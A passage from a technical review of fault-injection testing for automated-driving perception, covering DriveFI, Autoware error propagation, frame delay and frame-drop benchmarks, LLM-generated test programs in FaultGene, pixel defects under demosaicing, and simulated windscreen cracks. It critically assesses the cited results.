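Nascimento and colleagues tried every combination on their list, whereas DriveFI, the 2019 tool that found 460 hazards where random injection found none, used a prediction to choose which errors to try. It could corrupt values anywhere in the driving software, from an object's class or distance to the throttle command. Its selection method is still instructive, although the driving systems of that time are outdated.

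DriveFI measures danger by the safety potential

$$\delta = d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{stop}}$$

where $d_{\text{safe}}$ is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and $d_{\text{stop}}$ is how far it travels before it stops under its maximum comfortable braking. It calculates $\delta$ both along the road and sideways, and counts the lane boundary as an obstacle. The car is safe while $\delta$ is positive. The search then looks for faults that turn a positive value into a negative or zero one:

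$$F_{\text{crit}} = \{\, f : \delta > 0 \ \text{ and } \ \hat{\delta}_{\text{do}(f)} \le 0 \,\}$$

Here $\hat{\delta}_{\text{do}(f)}$ is the predicted safety potential after fault $f$. The prediction comes from a Bayesian network, a model in which arrows between variables show what influences what, and each variable's probability distribution depends on the variables pointing to it. The arrows follow the structure of the driving software. For example, planned throttle points to actual throttle. The network has three linked copies of this structure, one for each of three successive moments. Jha and colleagues trained it on simulated drives with and without random faults.

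For each scenario, the selection works as follows:

1. The simulator runs the scenario without a fault and records the variables at every time step.
2. DriveFI sets one variable in the Bayesian network to a corrupted value. It cuts the arrows leading into that variable, because the fault now determines the value, and keeps the arrows leading out.
3. The network predicts the car's speed and direction at the next time step, and the equations of motion give the new stopping distance.
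4. If the fault removes the safety margin, DriveFI adds it to the list.
5. The simulator runs the scenario again with each fault on the list, one at a time.

In one example, the car is following a motorway at 33.5 metres per second when another vehicle moves into its lane and the safety potential drops from 20 metres to 2. DriveFI raises the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment, and the car crashes. The same change a few seconds earlier would have used up only part of a much larger margin.

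The 561 selected faults came from three scenarios with Baidu's Apollo and were concentrated in 68 of 7,200 scenes. Typical scenes included the moment a pedestrian first entered the software's list of objects and the moment the car began to brake. Accidents involving a pedestrian made up 95% of the hazards, and lane violations made up 5%.

### How much faster than random injection?

Jha and colleagues calculated an acceleration of 3,690 times by dividing the 615 days needed to test every fault by the four hours the selection took. This leaves out the roughly 54 hours of simulation needed to check the selected faults. But the 615 days cover only one scenario, and the selection covered three. Testing every fault in all three would take 1,845 days, about 760 times as long as the 58 hours for selection and checking.

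A random search doesn't need to test every fault, so time per hazard found is a better comparison. The three scenarios have 295,200 possible faults, of which 460 are known to be hazardous, or about one in 640. At nine minutes per run, a random search would find one every four days on average. DriveFI found one about every eight minutes. The true gap may be smaller, because Jha and colleagues don't report how many hazards the Bayesian network missed. They could have estimated that number by injecting a random sample of the faults the network classed as harmless.

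Random campaigns on the same software outputs support the claim that hazardous moments are rare. No single fault at a random moment caused a hazard, even with the values from DriveFI's selected injections. Some campaigns instead corrupted an output for 10 to 100 consecutive scenes, and a few of those runs became hazardous.

More than half of the 41 fault types, including a wrong object class from the camera, never appeared in the selection. Faults in the object class output by sensor fusion accounted for 15% of the selected faults. A single wrong class from the camera evidently had little effect unless the error remained after fusion. But every selected fault lasted only one scene, so this is weak evidence about the effect of a camera that is wrong for a minute.

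### How the driving software absorbs errors

Brief errors often disappear, partly because a tracker links an object's detections from frame to frame and keeps the object on its list for a while when a detection fails. In Jha and colleagues' processor tests, some misclassifications lasted up to eight frames, or about a second, before the software corrected them.

In *BRAUM* (2022), Gan, Whatmough and colleagues traced what happens to errors in Autoware, an open-source driving system, connected to the CARLA simulator. Over 30 days, they injected 14,196 faults into 23 software modules. Some faults flipped bits in the processor, and others falsified a module's output to imitate attacks or software bugs. To learn the normal range of each output, they repeated the drive 5,000 times without a fault. After each injection, they worked backwards through the modules from the commands to the car to find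 where the error had disappeared.

Suppose that the camera detector puts a pedestrian in the wrong place. The error then meets several obstacles:

1. The first fusion step compares the label, position and size of the camera's box with those of the lidar's boxes. If none matches, it discards the camera's box and keeps the lidar's.
2. The second fusion step combines the remaining boxes with the raw lidar points to make a map of occupied space. Even if the pedestrian's box has vanished, the points still mark the place as occupied.
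3. The planner reads some values only under certain conditions. A wrong stopping point has no effect if the program skips the instruction that uses it.
4. A filter near the end smooths the commands. In one example, it reduced an error from 62.1% to 35.4%.

The second step combines two sets of obstacles, so it can restore a missing obstacle but can't remove a ghost. Only the comparison in the first step protects against a ghost in the camera data.

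The table gives the share of injected errors that reached the commands from some of the modules.

| Module | Errors that reached the commands |
|---|---|
| All seven perception modules | 0% |
| Position estimate from lidar | 23.4% |
| Speed adjustment for obstacles | 36.3% |
| Path following | 17.8% |
| Smoothing filter | 69.2% |
| Final command output | 80.6% |
| Choice of driving state | 100% |

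Errors close to the commands have few modules left to pass through. The smoothing filter stopped some small errors, but every error of more than about 20% got through.

The 0% for perception doesn't show that Autoware can do without a camera. Gan and colleagues count an output as corrupted only if it lies far outside the normal range, so a slight but lasting pull to one side could go unnoticed. The lidar was intact whenever the camera data were wrong, and the list of tested modules includes no traffic-light recogniser. Apollo also combined camera and lidar in the FADE tests, yet the worst camera faults led to violations in about a third of the scenarios. Those faults were persistent, and a search had chosen their settings.

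Even after an error reaches the driving commands, the car can correct it on the road. When Jha and colleagues corrupted the throttle for 30 consecutive scenes in NVIDIA's system, the car sped up, and the software then braked until it had undone the effect. In an Apollo run with the same number of throttle faults, the car had too little time left to stop. NVIDIA's system also performed better than Apollo when obstacles or lanes disappeared from its data, partly because a separate neural network detected free road surface.

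### Ten scattered misses and ten in a row

Injecting errors into the object list takes little compute and shows which errors a planner can tolerate. However, the experimenter has to decide how the errors are distributed over time. The simplest choice is an independent random draw for each frame, but this models a dirty lens poorly because the dirt stays in place from one frame to the next.

Suppose a camera delivers ten frames per second and a tracker drops an object after three misses in a row. A stopped car is in view for 100 frames, and the detector misses it in ten of them.

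| | Scattered misses | Consecutive misses |
|---|---|---|
| Missed frames | 5, 15, 25, … 95 | 41 to 50 |
| Frames with a detection | 90% | 90% |
| Tracker drops the car | Never | At frame 43 |
| Planner has no record of the car | 0 seconds | 0.8 seconds |

The detector's recall is the same whether the misses are scattered or consecutive. With scattered misses, the tracker fills every gap and the stopped car stays on the planner's list throughout. With consecutive misses, the tracker fills frames 41 and 42, then drops the car until frame 51. At 50 km/h, the approaching vehicle covers 11 metres in that time. Many trackers also wait for several detections before they accept a new object. If this one requires three, the stopped car does not return to the list until frame 53, and the gap grows to one second.

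Independent draws almost never produce the second case. If each frame has a 10% chance of a miss, the chance of at least three misses in a row somewhere in the 100 frames is about 8%. The chance of ten in a row is about

$$0.1^{10} \times (1 + 90 \times 0.9) \approx 8 \times 10^{-9}$$

or one in 120 million. A spot of mud in front of the stopped car can produce such a gap every time.

Real trackers may tolerate more missed detections before dropping an object. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker drops an object after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. Such a tracker would lose the car only briefly in the example above, but mud that blocked the view for 14 frames would still lead to a crash.

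*The missing link* (2021), a paper on how to argue that a perception component is safe, makes the same distinction based on what causes the errors. Position errors caused by rain or snow can be treated as independent from one frame to the next, so an engineer can multiply their probabilities. Errors caused by the reflective paint of an oncoming car recur in every frame, and multiplying their probabilities would greatly underestimate the chance of a long series of errors. A crack in the lens also causes recurring errors, at least while the object stays behind the crack.

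### Evidence from simulated drives

In 2020, Piazzoni and colleagues tested the effect of the length of detection gaps by bypassing Apollo's perception and sending Apollo an object list from the simulator. In one scenario, Apollo approached a slower vehicle on a straight road and followed it to a red light. The error model was a two-state Markov chain that switched at random between sending Apollo the vehicle's position and withholding it. The chain has separate settings for the overall share of time with a detection and the average time in a state before switching.

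The second setting makes a large difference to a tracker. With independent misses at a rate of 10%, a gap lasts 1.1 frames on average and only 1% of gaps reach three frames. If the average gap is ten frames, 81% reach three frames, even with the same overall miss rate. Piazzoni and colleagues tried average gaps of up to 10 seconds because they suspected that losing an object for a long time could matter more than the average error.

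The intersection experiment by Nascimento and colleagues offers some evidence that the distribution of perception errors over time matters, as well as their average amount. At a setting of 10%, an intermittent hallucination is active in about 10% of the control cycles, spread across every run, while a permanent one is active in every cycle of about 10% of the runs. The average amount of hallucination is roughly the same, but the implied collision rate was 3.0% for the intermittent kind and 4.8% for the permanent kind, compared with 1.3% in the baseline. Concentrating the errors in fewer runs about doubled the number of additional collisions. Both groups had the injection module switched on, so the unexplained difference from the baseline runs should matter less when comparing them.

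Errors can also be correlated between objects. One patch of mud may hide both a pedestrian and the cyclist beside her, while independent draws would usually leave at least one of them visible. *EMPERROR* (2024) notes that a real detector's errors often depend on an object's position and orientation, the objects around it and the map. It searches for plausible errors that push a planner towards unsafe behaviour, which is more informative than removing objects at random. Of the six hallucinations, the blind region most resembles a dirty lens because it removes every car in one direction, but a 40° sector is a very large patch of dirt, with sharper edges than most smears.

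### Connecting image faults to perception errors

An injected perception error isn't tied to a particular camera fault. If removing a pedestrian from the detector's output for one second leads to a collision, the developer still doesn't know whether rain, a scratch or a lost frame could make the detector miss a pedestrian for that long. Some injected errors may never occur with a given camera, and a real fault may produce a combination of errors that nobody thought to inject.

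One remedy is to learn the error model from a real detector. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) did this with Apollo's perception software and the nuScenes recordings, then compared camera, lidar and combined setups in simulated drives. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022) reports that a trained substitute for a lidar detector reduced computation in CARLA and missed objects in much the same way as the original.

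A model fitted to recordings from clean, working cameras won't reproduce the errors a dirty lens causes, even if it otherwise imitates the detector well. To include them, a developer would have to run the detector on sequences of damaged images and record which objects disappear, where in the picture, and for how many frames. The simulator could then reproduce those gaps in thousands of drives without rendering more images. The sequences would need to contain moving traffic, because scores from separate images, such as those for the six Florence detectors, don't show how long an object stays missing.

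## Late and misaligned images in hardware-in-the-loop tests

*From Code to Road* (2026) explains that in CARLA's synchronous mode, the simulated world advances only after all the calculations have finished. A network that needs two seconds per image therefore drives as well there as one that needs 20 milliseconds. On a real road, the slower network would be acting on images that were already two seconds old.

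Hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) testing removes this advantage. The real driving computer runs its software on a test bench, and a second computer sends it simulated or recorded sensor data at the rate real sensors would. In a closed-loop bench, the driving commands go back to the second computer, which moves the simulated car. Everything runs in real time, so the simulated car keeps moving even if a crowded junction overloads the driving computer's processor and makes it send commands late or skip a frame.

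Such delays can be large. *SWIFT* describes a driving system in which one full update of the surroundings takes about 942 milliseconds. A separate fast path takes about 110 milliseconds and keeps the car responsive between updates.

### Four metres in 200 milliseconds

The effect of a late image on distance is simple to calculate. At a speed $v$ and a delay $L$, the car travels $vL$ before it can act on the image. At 20 metres per second and 200 milliseconds, that is

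$$20 \times 0.2 = 4 \text{ metres}$$

At 20 m/s, if an image that is 0.2 seconds late shows a stationary obstacle 40 metres ahead, the obstacle is really 36 metres ahead. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff* (Weng and Yun, 2026) adds the distance travelled during the delay, here 4 metres, to the braking distance $v^2/2a$, where $a$ is the deceleration, much as Kayotee did. At 6 m/s², the car needs 33.3 metres to brake and 37.3 metres in total. If it brakes at the last moment that would be safe without the delay, it still needs 4 metres to stop when it reaches the obstacle, and hits it at $\sqrt{2 \times 6 \times 4} = 6.9$ metres per second, or about 25 km/h.

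For a moving obstacle, the distance error depends on its speed relative to the car. If the car ahead is driving at the same speed, a late image gives the right distance but hides the first 200 milliseconds of that car's braking. In a bend, a late image shows objects at the wrong angle. A car turning at 20° per second has turned another 4° by the time it uses the image, which puts an object 20 metres away about 1.4 metres to the side of its true position. A camera that had turned 4° on its mount would cause the same error.

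Software can correct much of this if each image records when the camera took it. The software can then calculate how far the car has moved since and subtract those 4 metres. The correction fails if the timestamp is wrong, and it can't reveal anything that entered the scene after the image was taken.

### How much delay a driving network tolerates

Weng and Yun tested a network that drives from single camera images in CARLA. They imitated delays by holding back each new command while the old one stayed in force, much as AVFI had done, and didn't measure delays on a vehicle computer. Each version of the network drove 12 runs per delay. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, each version completed at least 11 of the 12 runs. At 200 milliseconds, no version completed more than one, and collisions occurred in 83% to 100% of runs.

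In the runs with delays of 100 milliseconds or more, Weng and Yun lengthened the interval between decisions to match the delay. At 200 milliseconds, the network therefore made only five decisions per second, and each command stayed in force until its image was 400 milliseconds old, twice the nominal delay. The experiment can't show how much of the harm came from old images and how much from infrequent decisions.

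*SWIFT* has the same limitation because it makes a new decision only when the previous one takes effect. Over 660 runs per delay, its average driving score was 75.62 at 100 milliseconds, 50.24 at 500 and 11.32 at 1,000. It completed routes successfully in 52% of runs at the shortest delay and in under 1% at the longest.

Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, delayed the camera images. One computer ran CARLA and sent the camera video over a network to another, which found the lane and returned steering commands. They added the delay with a network tool and confirmed it using timestamps in the video. At 30 km/h, the car completed every run with 150 milliseconds of video delay but fewer than half with 225. It began to swing from side to side as its corrections came too late. Delaying the commands as well made performance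 worse.

The lane finder used conventional image processing, so the exact limit is weak evidence about neural networks. The 30 runs per delay were also less informative than 30 different drives, because they repeated six routes five times with a deterministic controller. But the frames kept arriving at their usual rate, so the likely cause here is the age of the images.

A limit on image delay in milliseconds doesn't carry over to a vehicle with a different speed. Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer (2026), in *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving*, delayed the images in a simulated copy of their miniature car by up to 300 milliseconds. The car never left its route, but at 0.15 metres per second it moves less than 5 centimetres in that time.

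Their measurements on the real miniature car also show how irregular delays can be. The median time from taking an image to adjusting the motors was 59.5 milliseconds, of which the neural network took only about 2.5. In 5% of cases the delay exceeded 118.7 milliseconds, and the longest was 308.1. The wireless link delivered frames unevenly, with gaps of up to 1.04 seconds. A timer that sets the speed to zero after half a second without a new command let the car coast safely through the longest gap. A test with a constant delay at the median would not have included the long delays or the gaps, and so would not have triggered the timer.

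### Frame drops on the FaultGene bench

*FaultGene* reports how often a simulated car fails when its driving computer loses camera frames. The tests use the ADDT bench, which *ADDT* (2025) introduced. A workstation runs CARLA and sends either six low-resolution or three higher-resolution camera streams over a network cable to an NVIDIA Jetson, a small computer for robots and vehicles. The cameras deliver 10 frames per second, and the Jetson returns 100 commands per second.

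The Jetson runs one of two driving systems. The modular one combines FastBEV, a bird's-eye-view network, with a separate planner and controller. The other is PilotNet, a single network that turns the front camera's image into a steering command and can only keep to a lane.

The injector delays the timestamps of sensor data. The perception model tolerates data that arrive somewhat out of order, but the bench treats a frame as dropped if its delay exceeds a certain limit. At 10 frames per second, one dropped frame means that the newest image is 200 milliseconds old just before the next frame arrives, as in the 4-metre example.

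The table shows the share of missions that succeeded at each rate of dropped frames. Engineers prepared the ADDT tests by hand, and a language model wrote the FaultGene tests in the last column.

| System and manoeuvre | ADDT, 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | FaultGene, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, following a vehicle | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% | 92.4% |
| Modular, sharp bend | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 88.8% | 86.2% |
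| Modular, overtaking | 97.1% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 54.6% | 62.3% |
| PilotNet, lane following | 100% | 100% | 94.2% | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| PilotNet, sharp bend | 98.4% | 98.4% | 92.6% | 84.6% | 82.6% |

The table has no row for golden (fault-free) runs, but success is so high at 1% frame loss that the steep fall at higher rates must come almost entirely from the lost frames. The ADDT percentages for the modular system are all multiples of 1/240, which suggests that each comes from 240 runs. If so, the 95% interval for overtaking success at 10% frame loss is 48% to 61%, far below the success rates for the other two manoeuvres.

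*FaultGene* attributes the result for overtaking to the need for consistent images over time. That is plausible, since the car has to judge how fast other vehicles are moving. Another possible explanation is that overtaking takes longer or leaves less room for error. The frame-loss benchmarks on recorded images removed at least a third of the frames, so they couldn't have shown that losing one frame in ten can make a manoeuvre fail.

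As with missed detections, losing consecutive frames would probably do more harm than losing scattered ones. *FaultGene* doesn't state which pattern it used, or whether all the cameras lost their frames at the same moment, which would be a much larger fault than losing one view out of six.

These failures can be attributed to the camera data, because every sensor-fault result in *FaultGene* concerns camera frames, not lidar or radar data. Neither driving system has a lidar that could compensate for faulty frames, as Apollo's might.

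Besides camera faults, the bench injects computing faults into the processors. Flipping one, three or five bits in the modular system did the least harm in the perception module and the most in the control module, much as Gan and colleagues had found in Autoware.

The real hardware's contribution is less clear, because the experimenters set the drop rates and could have dropped the same frames in an ordinary simulation. Running the test both ways would show whether the Jetson's own delays make lost frames more dangerous.

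### Errors in the calibration

The second kind of sensor fault on the bench is a wrong calibration. A multi-camera system stores the position and direction of each camera, known as its extrinsic parameters. To find out what is at a certain place on the road, the software calculates where that place should appear in each image:

$$\mathbf{p} \sim K(R\,\mathbf{X} + \mathbf{t})$$

Here $\mathbf{X}$ is the point in the car's coordinates, $R$ and $\mathbf{t}$ describe the camera's direction and position, $K$ describes the lens and sensor, and $\mathbf{p}$ is the resulting pixel. ADDT adds errors to $R$ and $\mathbf{t}$, so the software uses the wrong part of each image even though the images themselves are unchanged.

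If the focal length is 1,000 pixels, a 1° error shifts the lookup by about 17 pixels near the middle of the image. A car 1.8 metres wide appears 45 pixels wide at 40 metres and 18 pixels wide at 100 metres. The shifted lookup would still cover part of the nearer car but would almost entirely miss the distant one.

*FaultGene* describes these faults but doesn't report success rates for them. *NCGR* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured their effect in an open-loop test on nuScenes images. BEVFormer's detection score was 28.0% with changing calibration errors in five cameras, and a network trained to correct the lookup positions reached 39.7%. The base version of BEVFormer scored 51.7% on clean data in RoboBEV, though the two studies may not have used the same version.

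Changing the stored calibration values is equivalent to moving the camera only if the software uses them. PilotNet maps pixels directly to steering without using the calibration file, so a wrong entry there should not affect it. If the real camera were knocked sideways, the lane would shift in the image and PilotNet would probably steer wrongly. A test of that fault has to move the camera itself in the simulator, as FADE did in its tests of Apollo.

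### Test programs written by a language model

FaultGene's main purpose is to save engineers the work of programming each test. The language model doesn't decide which faults to try. An engineer supplies a working traffic scenario and specifies the type of fault, when it begins and how severe it is. During development, the procedure was:

1. The language model, Qwen3-14B, rewrites the scenario's program to include the fault, while keeping the road, the road users and the intended manoeuvre.
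2. The bench runs the program with the driving system under test.
3. A second model, which can process video, scores features of the run, such as whether another car cuts in. FaultGene compares these scores with those from a test that engineers built by hand.
4. A separate check looks for signs that the fault mattered, including near-collisions, interrupted manoeuvres and failed missions. It rejects runs in which the fault never began or traffic was deadlocked.
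5. If the program fails a check, the language model receives a description of the problem and tries again.

The developers then trained the language model on 600 corrected programs. In normal use, it writes each program in one attempt, and the only remaining checks are whether the syntax is valid and the program compiles. Neither check guarantees that the fault will have the intended effect.

They compared the trained model with a language model that got one attempt and no such training, using 200 combinations of scenario and fault held out from training. For the modular system, 96% of the trained model's programs compiled, compared with 68% for the other model, and 93% of those ran to the end, compared with 81%. The share of usable programs was therefore about 89%, compared with 55%. The trained model also matched the handmade tests more closely, scoring 0.89 out of 1 compared with 0.45,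 but the video model that calculated this score had also helped to select the training programs. A simple template that inserts a fault into an existing scenario would have been a useful third baseline.

The check in step 4 could bias the tests towards harmful faults, because its feedback may lead to a more severe fault when the first one has too little effect. The frame-drop results show little sign of this. The generated tests came within 4 percentage points of the handmade ones everywhere except in overtaking at 10%, where they were easier. This agreement shows that the model can imitate the handmade tests, but it doesn't show that either set predicts what a real car would do.

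*FaultGene* estimates that preparation takes 10 minutes per type of fault instead of 12 hours, a 72-fold reduction. For a campaign of 1,000 runs and 20 fault types, the total falls only from 440 to about 203 hours, because the bench must still run every test in real time. The estimate leaves out the development work. At the assumed 12 minutes per run, one handmade run and one generated run for each of the 600 training combinations would take 240 hours, about as much time as the faster preparation saves over the campaign.

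### Recorded road data on a production controller

In 2019, engineers used a tool to insert faults into DriveCore, a central computer for automated driving from the car supplier Visteon, while it processed recorded road data. The tool inserted the faults at several levels of the software and system. Real recordings are a good test of whether the safety monitoring recognises a fault because they contain reflections, worn markings and odd vehicles that simulators tend to leave out.

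But recorded images don't change in response to the software's commands. Suppose the recorded car braked for a stopped lorry, and an injected fault now hides the lorry from the software. The computer gives no command to brake, yet the next images show the car slowing down because the recorded car did. The test can show that the command was missing or came 200 milliseconds late. A calculation like the one above or a closed-loop test is needed to determine whether the car would have hit the lorry.

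Production controllers also make it hard to replay a recording. NI (2023), a supplier of test equipment, says these controllers check the camera stream for checksums and for counters that advance with every frame. A plain recording fails these checks, and the controller shuts the function down. Engineers often switch the checks off for bench tests, but then the software they test differs from the version in the car. This is a serious drawback when testing camera faults, because the disabled checks might have caught the fault.

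The alternative is to imitate the camera's electronics closely enough to pass the checks. Rai (2026), in *How GM “breaks” camera streams on purpose to help build safer vehicles*, describes a programmable chip that General Motors connects to the vehicle computer in place of a camera. The chip can freeze the picture, cut off lines, omit the end-of-frame marker or send a wrong checksum, and it can repeat a fault at exactly the same frame number. The pictures are generated test patterns instead of road scenes, and Rai gives no driving results. The method tests whether the computer detects a broken stream. A wrong checksum should be easy to detect, but if a camera keeps sending the same picture with valid checksums and advancing counters, the computer has to compare the pictures to detect the freeze.

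## How closely simulated faults match real camera damage

The General Motors chip damages image data between the camera and the computer. Most of the campaigns described so far insert faults even later, in the finished colour picture. A faulty sensor produces bad values much earlier, and the camera's electronics process them before they reach any neural network.

Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) write in *SoK* that the sensor chip in a vehicle camera may correct defective pixels and reduce noise before the ISP (image signal processor) demosaics the raw image. The system also uses the finished picture to set the exposure of the next one. If dirt dims the whole view, a real camera can therefore lengthen its exposure and recover some of the lost light. Darkening the finished picture in software does not trigger this response.

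### One stuck photosite

Suppose the camera faces a plain grey wall and every photosite reads 100, except for one green photosite stuck at 255. The simplest demosaicing method is bilinear interpolation, which fills in each missing colour with the average of the nearest photosites of that colour. A red or blue photosite has four green neighbours, and course slides from Simon Fraser University give its green value as their average. Next to the stuck photosite, this is

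$$G = \frac{255 + 100 + 100 + 100}{4} = 138.75$$

The stuck photosite has four such neighbours, so five pixels change. Their red and blue values stay at 100, and the picture shows a bright green dot with a faint green cross around it.

Meneses (2021) explains in *What Creates Noticeable Defects on Digital Imagers?* that a stuck red or blue photosite changes nine pixels. These colours are rarer than green on the sensor, so each reading contributes to more estimates. For a green defect, Meneses writes that each neighbour receives half of the extra brightness. This must be a slip, because averaging four values gives a quarter, and only a quarter fits the thesis's finding that the total extra brightness doubles.

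The same calculation for a dead photosite, which always reads 0, shows how it differs from a black dot painted on the finished picture:

| Fault on a grey patch of 100 | Centre pixel (red, green, blue) | Pixels changed | Sum of all changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead green photosite | 100, 0, 100 | 5 | 200 |
| Dead red photosite | 0, 100, 100 | 9 | 400 |
| Dead blue photosite | 100, 100, 0 | 9 | 400 |
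| Painted black dot | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 300 |

Half of the photosites are green, so the average sum for a dead photosite is also 300. The painted dot therefore has about the right total effect, but it puts all of it on one pixel and leaves out the colour. Other demosaicing methods produce different patterns. In Meneses's tests, one that uses median filtering spread a red defect over fewer neighbours but shifted its colour towards pink. JPEG compression enlarged the damaged area further.

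### When the camera repairs the fault

A correction step may remove the defect before any of this happens. *FixPix* (Sarkar, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual methods. Manufacturers test each sensor and store a map of its bad pixels, but the map can't include pixels that fail later. One common method for catching those flags a pixel if it has the highest or lowest value in its 3-by-3 neighbourhood and replaces it with the median of its neighbours. In the grey patch, this turns 255 back into 100. The finished picture is then identical to the one from the golden run, so the network never receives the fault.

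This method fails when defects lie close together. If two neighbouring photosites are stuck at 255 and 240, it corrects only the first, which has the highest value. *Robust Defect Pixel Detection and Correction for Bayer Imaging Systems* (2017) presents a method that also finds pairs, but larger clusters are harder. A tester also can't assume that every camera corrects its defects, since Meneses reports that cameras often leave hot pixels (ones that are too bright) in place before demosaicing.

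Ceccarelli and Secci painted up to 500 black dots on finished KITTI images and found little effect on the detectors. In a camera that corrects isolated defects, the true effect could be zero. The experiment doesn't test cameras without correction, where 500 dead photosites would change about 3,500 pixels, most only slightly. That is 0.75% of the image, compared with 0.1% for 500 painted dots.

A full line of dead pixels is more serious because a method that checks small neighbourhoods has few good values to work with. Demosaicing also changes how the line looks. If a row of alternating green and red photosites fails while the camera faces the grey wall, its pixels keep their full blue value, which comes from the rows above and below. This produces a blue line three pixels wide with paler edges, whereas Ceccarelli and Secci painted a black line one pixel wide.

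Image size also affects how closely a simulated fault matches real damage. The Florence driving network received images of 384 by 160 pixels. If a camera takes an image five times as wide and five times as high, and the ISP shrinks it by averaging blocks of pixels, one black pixel in the small image corresponds to a block of 25 dead photosites. The test with a single dead pixel therefore simulated more damage than one dead photosite would cause in such a camera.

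Sarkar and colleagues avoided these problems by inserting their defects into raw images from a phone and a Canon camera, but they tested methods for finding and repairing bad pixels, not a driving network. Driving datasets such as KITTI usually provide finished pictures. An experimenter could approximate the raw image by keeping only one colour value per pixel in the Bayer pattern, then insert the fault and demosaic the image again. The golden run would need the same processing without the fault, because repeating the demosaicing blurs the picture slightly.

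### Cracks calculated from an impact

Ceccarelli and Secci used ready-made pictures of scratches for their broken lenses. Prabhakar, Girnar and Kusari, in *Fractured Glass, Failing Cameras* (2026), calculate how a crack spreads through the glass in front of a camera. They had published an earlier version, *Generating camera failures as a class of physics-based adversarial examples* (2024). The detectors in both versions date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are of historical interest. The simulation works as follows:

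1. The program scatters 10,000 points at random over a flat sheet and joins them into a mesh of triangles.
2. It picks a random point and direction for the impact, with a force of 500 units.
3. It calculates the stress at each neighbouring point as $\sigma_j = \sigma_0 \cos\theta_j$, where $\theta_j$ is the angle between the direction of the impact and the direction to that point. A neighbour 30° off the line of impact receives 433 of the 500 units, and one 60° off receives 250.
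4. The crack advances along the edge with the most stress, and the program updates the points around it. This continues until the stress reaches a threshold of 300 units.
5. The program connects the highly stressed points by the shortest network of edges without loops and adds this to the crack's path, which gives a branching pattern.

The simulation uses a rule about stress to determine the crack's direction and branching. But its units don't correspond to a measured force or a particular kind of glass, and it models a flat sheet, unlike a lens. It can produce many plausible cracks, but it can't predict how a particular stone would damage a particular camera.

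To draw the crack, the program treats each segment as a tiny mirror and calculates how much light it reflects. It then blurs the crack, because glass directly in front of a camera is out of focus when the camera focuses on the road. This clearly improves on the 2024 version, which ignored such optical effects. The equations still leave out light from the street that bends as it passes through the crack. Simulating a crack takes about 1.6 seconds, compared with roughly 20 hours in an earlier high-resolution simulator.

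The researchers also did two experiments with real glass. In one, they photographed a parked car through broken tempered glass. In the other, they filmed traffic with a camera next to a coin-sized crack in a windscreen and ran the detector YOLOv8 on the video. The detector missed some vehicles and reported others that weren't there. In one case, its confidence in a real car rose from 0.75 to 0.92 when the car was behind the crack, perhaps because the crack added a clear edge. These examples show that real cracks can cause such errors, but not how often.

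For the main test, Prabhakar and colleagues collected 65 pictures of cracked glass from a stock image website and expanded them to 10,000 by shifting, flipping and cropping. They laid these over images from KITTI, COCO and BDD100K, another collection of street scenes, and did the same with 10,000 simulated cracks. The table gives average precision in percent, at a required overlap of 50%, because the paper doesn't give separate failure rates for the two kinds of crack.

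| Dataset and detector | Object | Clean | Pictures of real cracks | Simulated cracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, YOLOv8 | Car | 59.0 | 50.7 | 57.7 |
| | Truck | 12.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| | Pedestrian | 25.6 | 69.7 | 17.8 |
| BDD100K, PVTv2 | Car | 80.4 | 70.1 | 56.8 |
| | Truck | 62.0 | 52.8 | 52.0 |
| | Pedestrian | 66.5 | 54.3 | 26.0 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | Vehicles | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| | Food | 35.3 | 28.1 | 30.7 |
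| | Person | 0.035 | 0.024 | 0.024 |

Several of these numbers are hard to believe. A score of 0.035% for people in undamaged photographs means the detector found almost nobody, but Faster R-CNN normally detects people well. The most likely explanation is a scoring error, such as mismatched labels.

The pedestrian score on KITTI rose from 26% on clean images to 70% with real cracks. Prabhakar and colleagues again suggest that cracks can add helpful edges, but it seems more likely that the two scores are based on different pedestrians. They scored only the objects within the area of each crack pattern, and the real and simulated patterns cover different areas, so the single clean score can't be based on the same pedestrians as both the real-crack and simulated-crack scores.

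The KITTI scores in the 2026 version are also identical to those in the 2024 version, although the researchers changed the simulation and added the new rendering in between. They presumably carried over the old results, in which case the KITTI scores don't reflect the improved cracks.

BDD100K is the most useful of the three datasets. Truck detection fell 9 points with stock pictures of real cracks laid over the image and 10 points with simulated cracks. But pedestrian detection fell 12 points with the real cracks and 41 with the simulated ones, and car detection fell 10 and 24. The simulated cracks may have covered more of the image. If the stock pictures are representative of real cracks, a developer who relied on the simulated ones would have overestimated the harm to pedestrian detection more than threefold.

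Prabhakar and colleagues measured realism with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The divergence is 0 if the two sets of images are identical and grows as they differ. It was 0.36 between the simulated crack patterns and the stock pictures, and 2.43 between KITTI street scenes and photographs of cats. The street-and-cat figure is a very easy standard to meet, since any two drawings of thin lines probably resemble each other more than a street resembles a cat. A better standard would be the divergence between two separate collections of real cracks.

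The researchers also conclude that adding cracks to images does not significantly shift their distribution. If so, the measure barely changes when a crack is added, and it can hardly be used to distinguish a realistic crack from an unrealistic one. To find out whether a simulated crack is realistic enough for testing, one could photograph the same scenes with and without a real crack in front of the camera, simulate that crack on the clean photographs, and check whether the detector misses the same objects with the simulated crack as with the real one.

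### Radiation, broken lines and dust in space

Spacecraft engineers have to work with simulated faults because they can't retrieve a damaged camera. In *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation*, Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues (2025) produced 5,000 artificial images of the comet 67P with such faults. They made the images for Astrone KI, a planned craft meant to navigate by camera as it moves about on a small body such as a comet.

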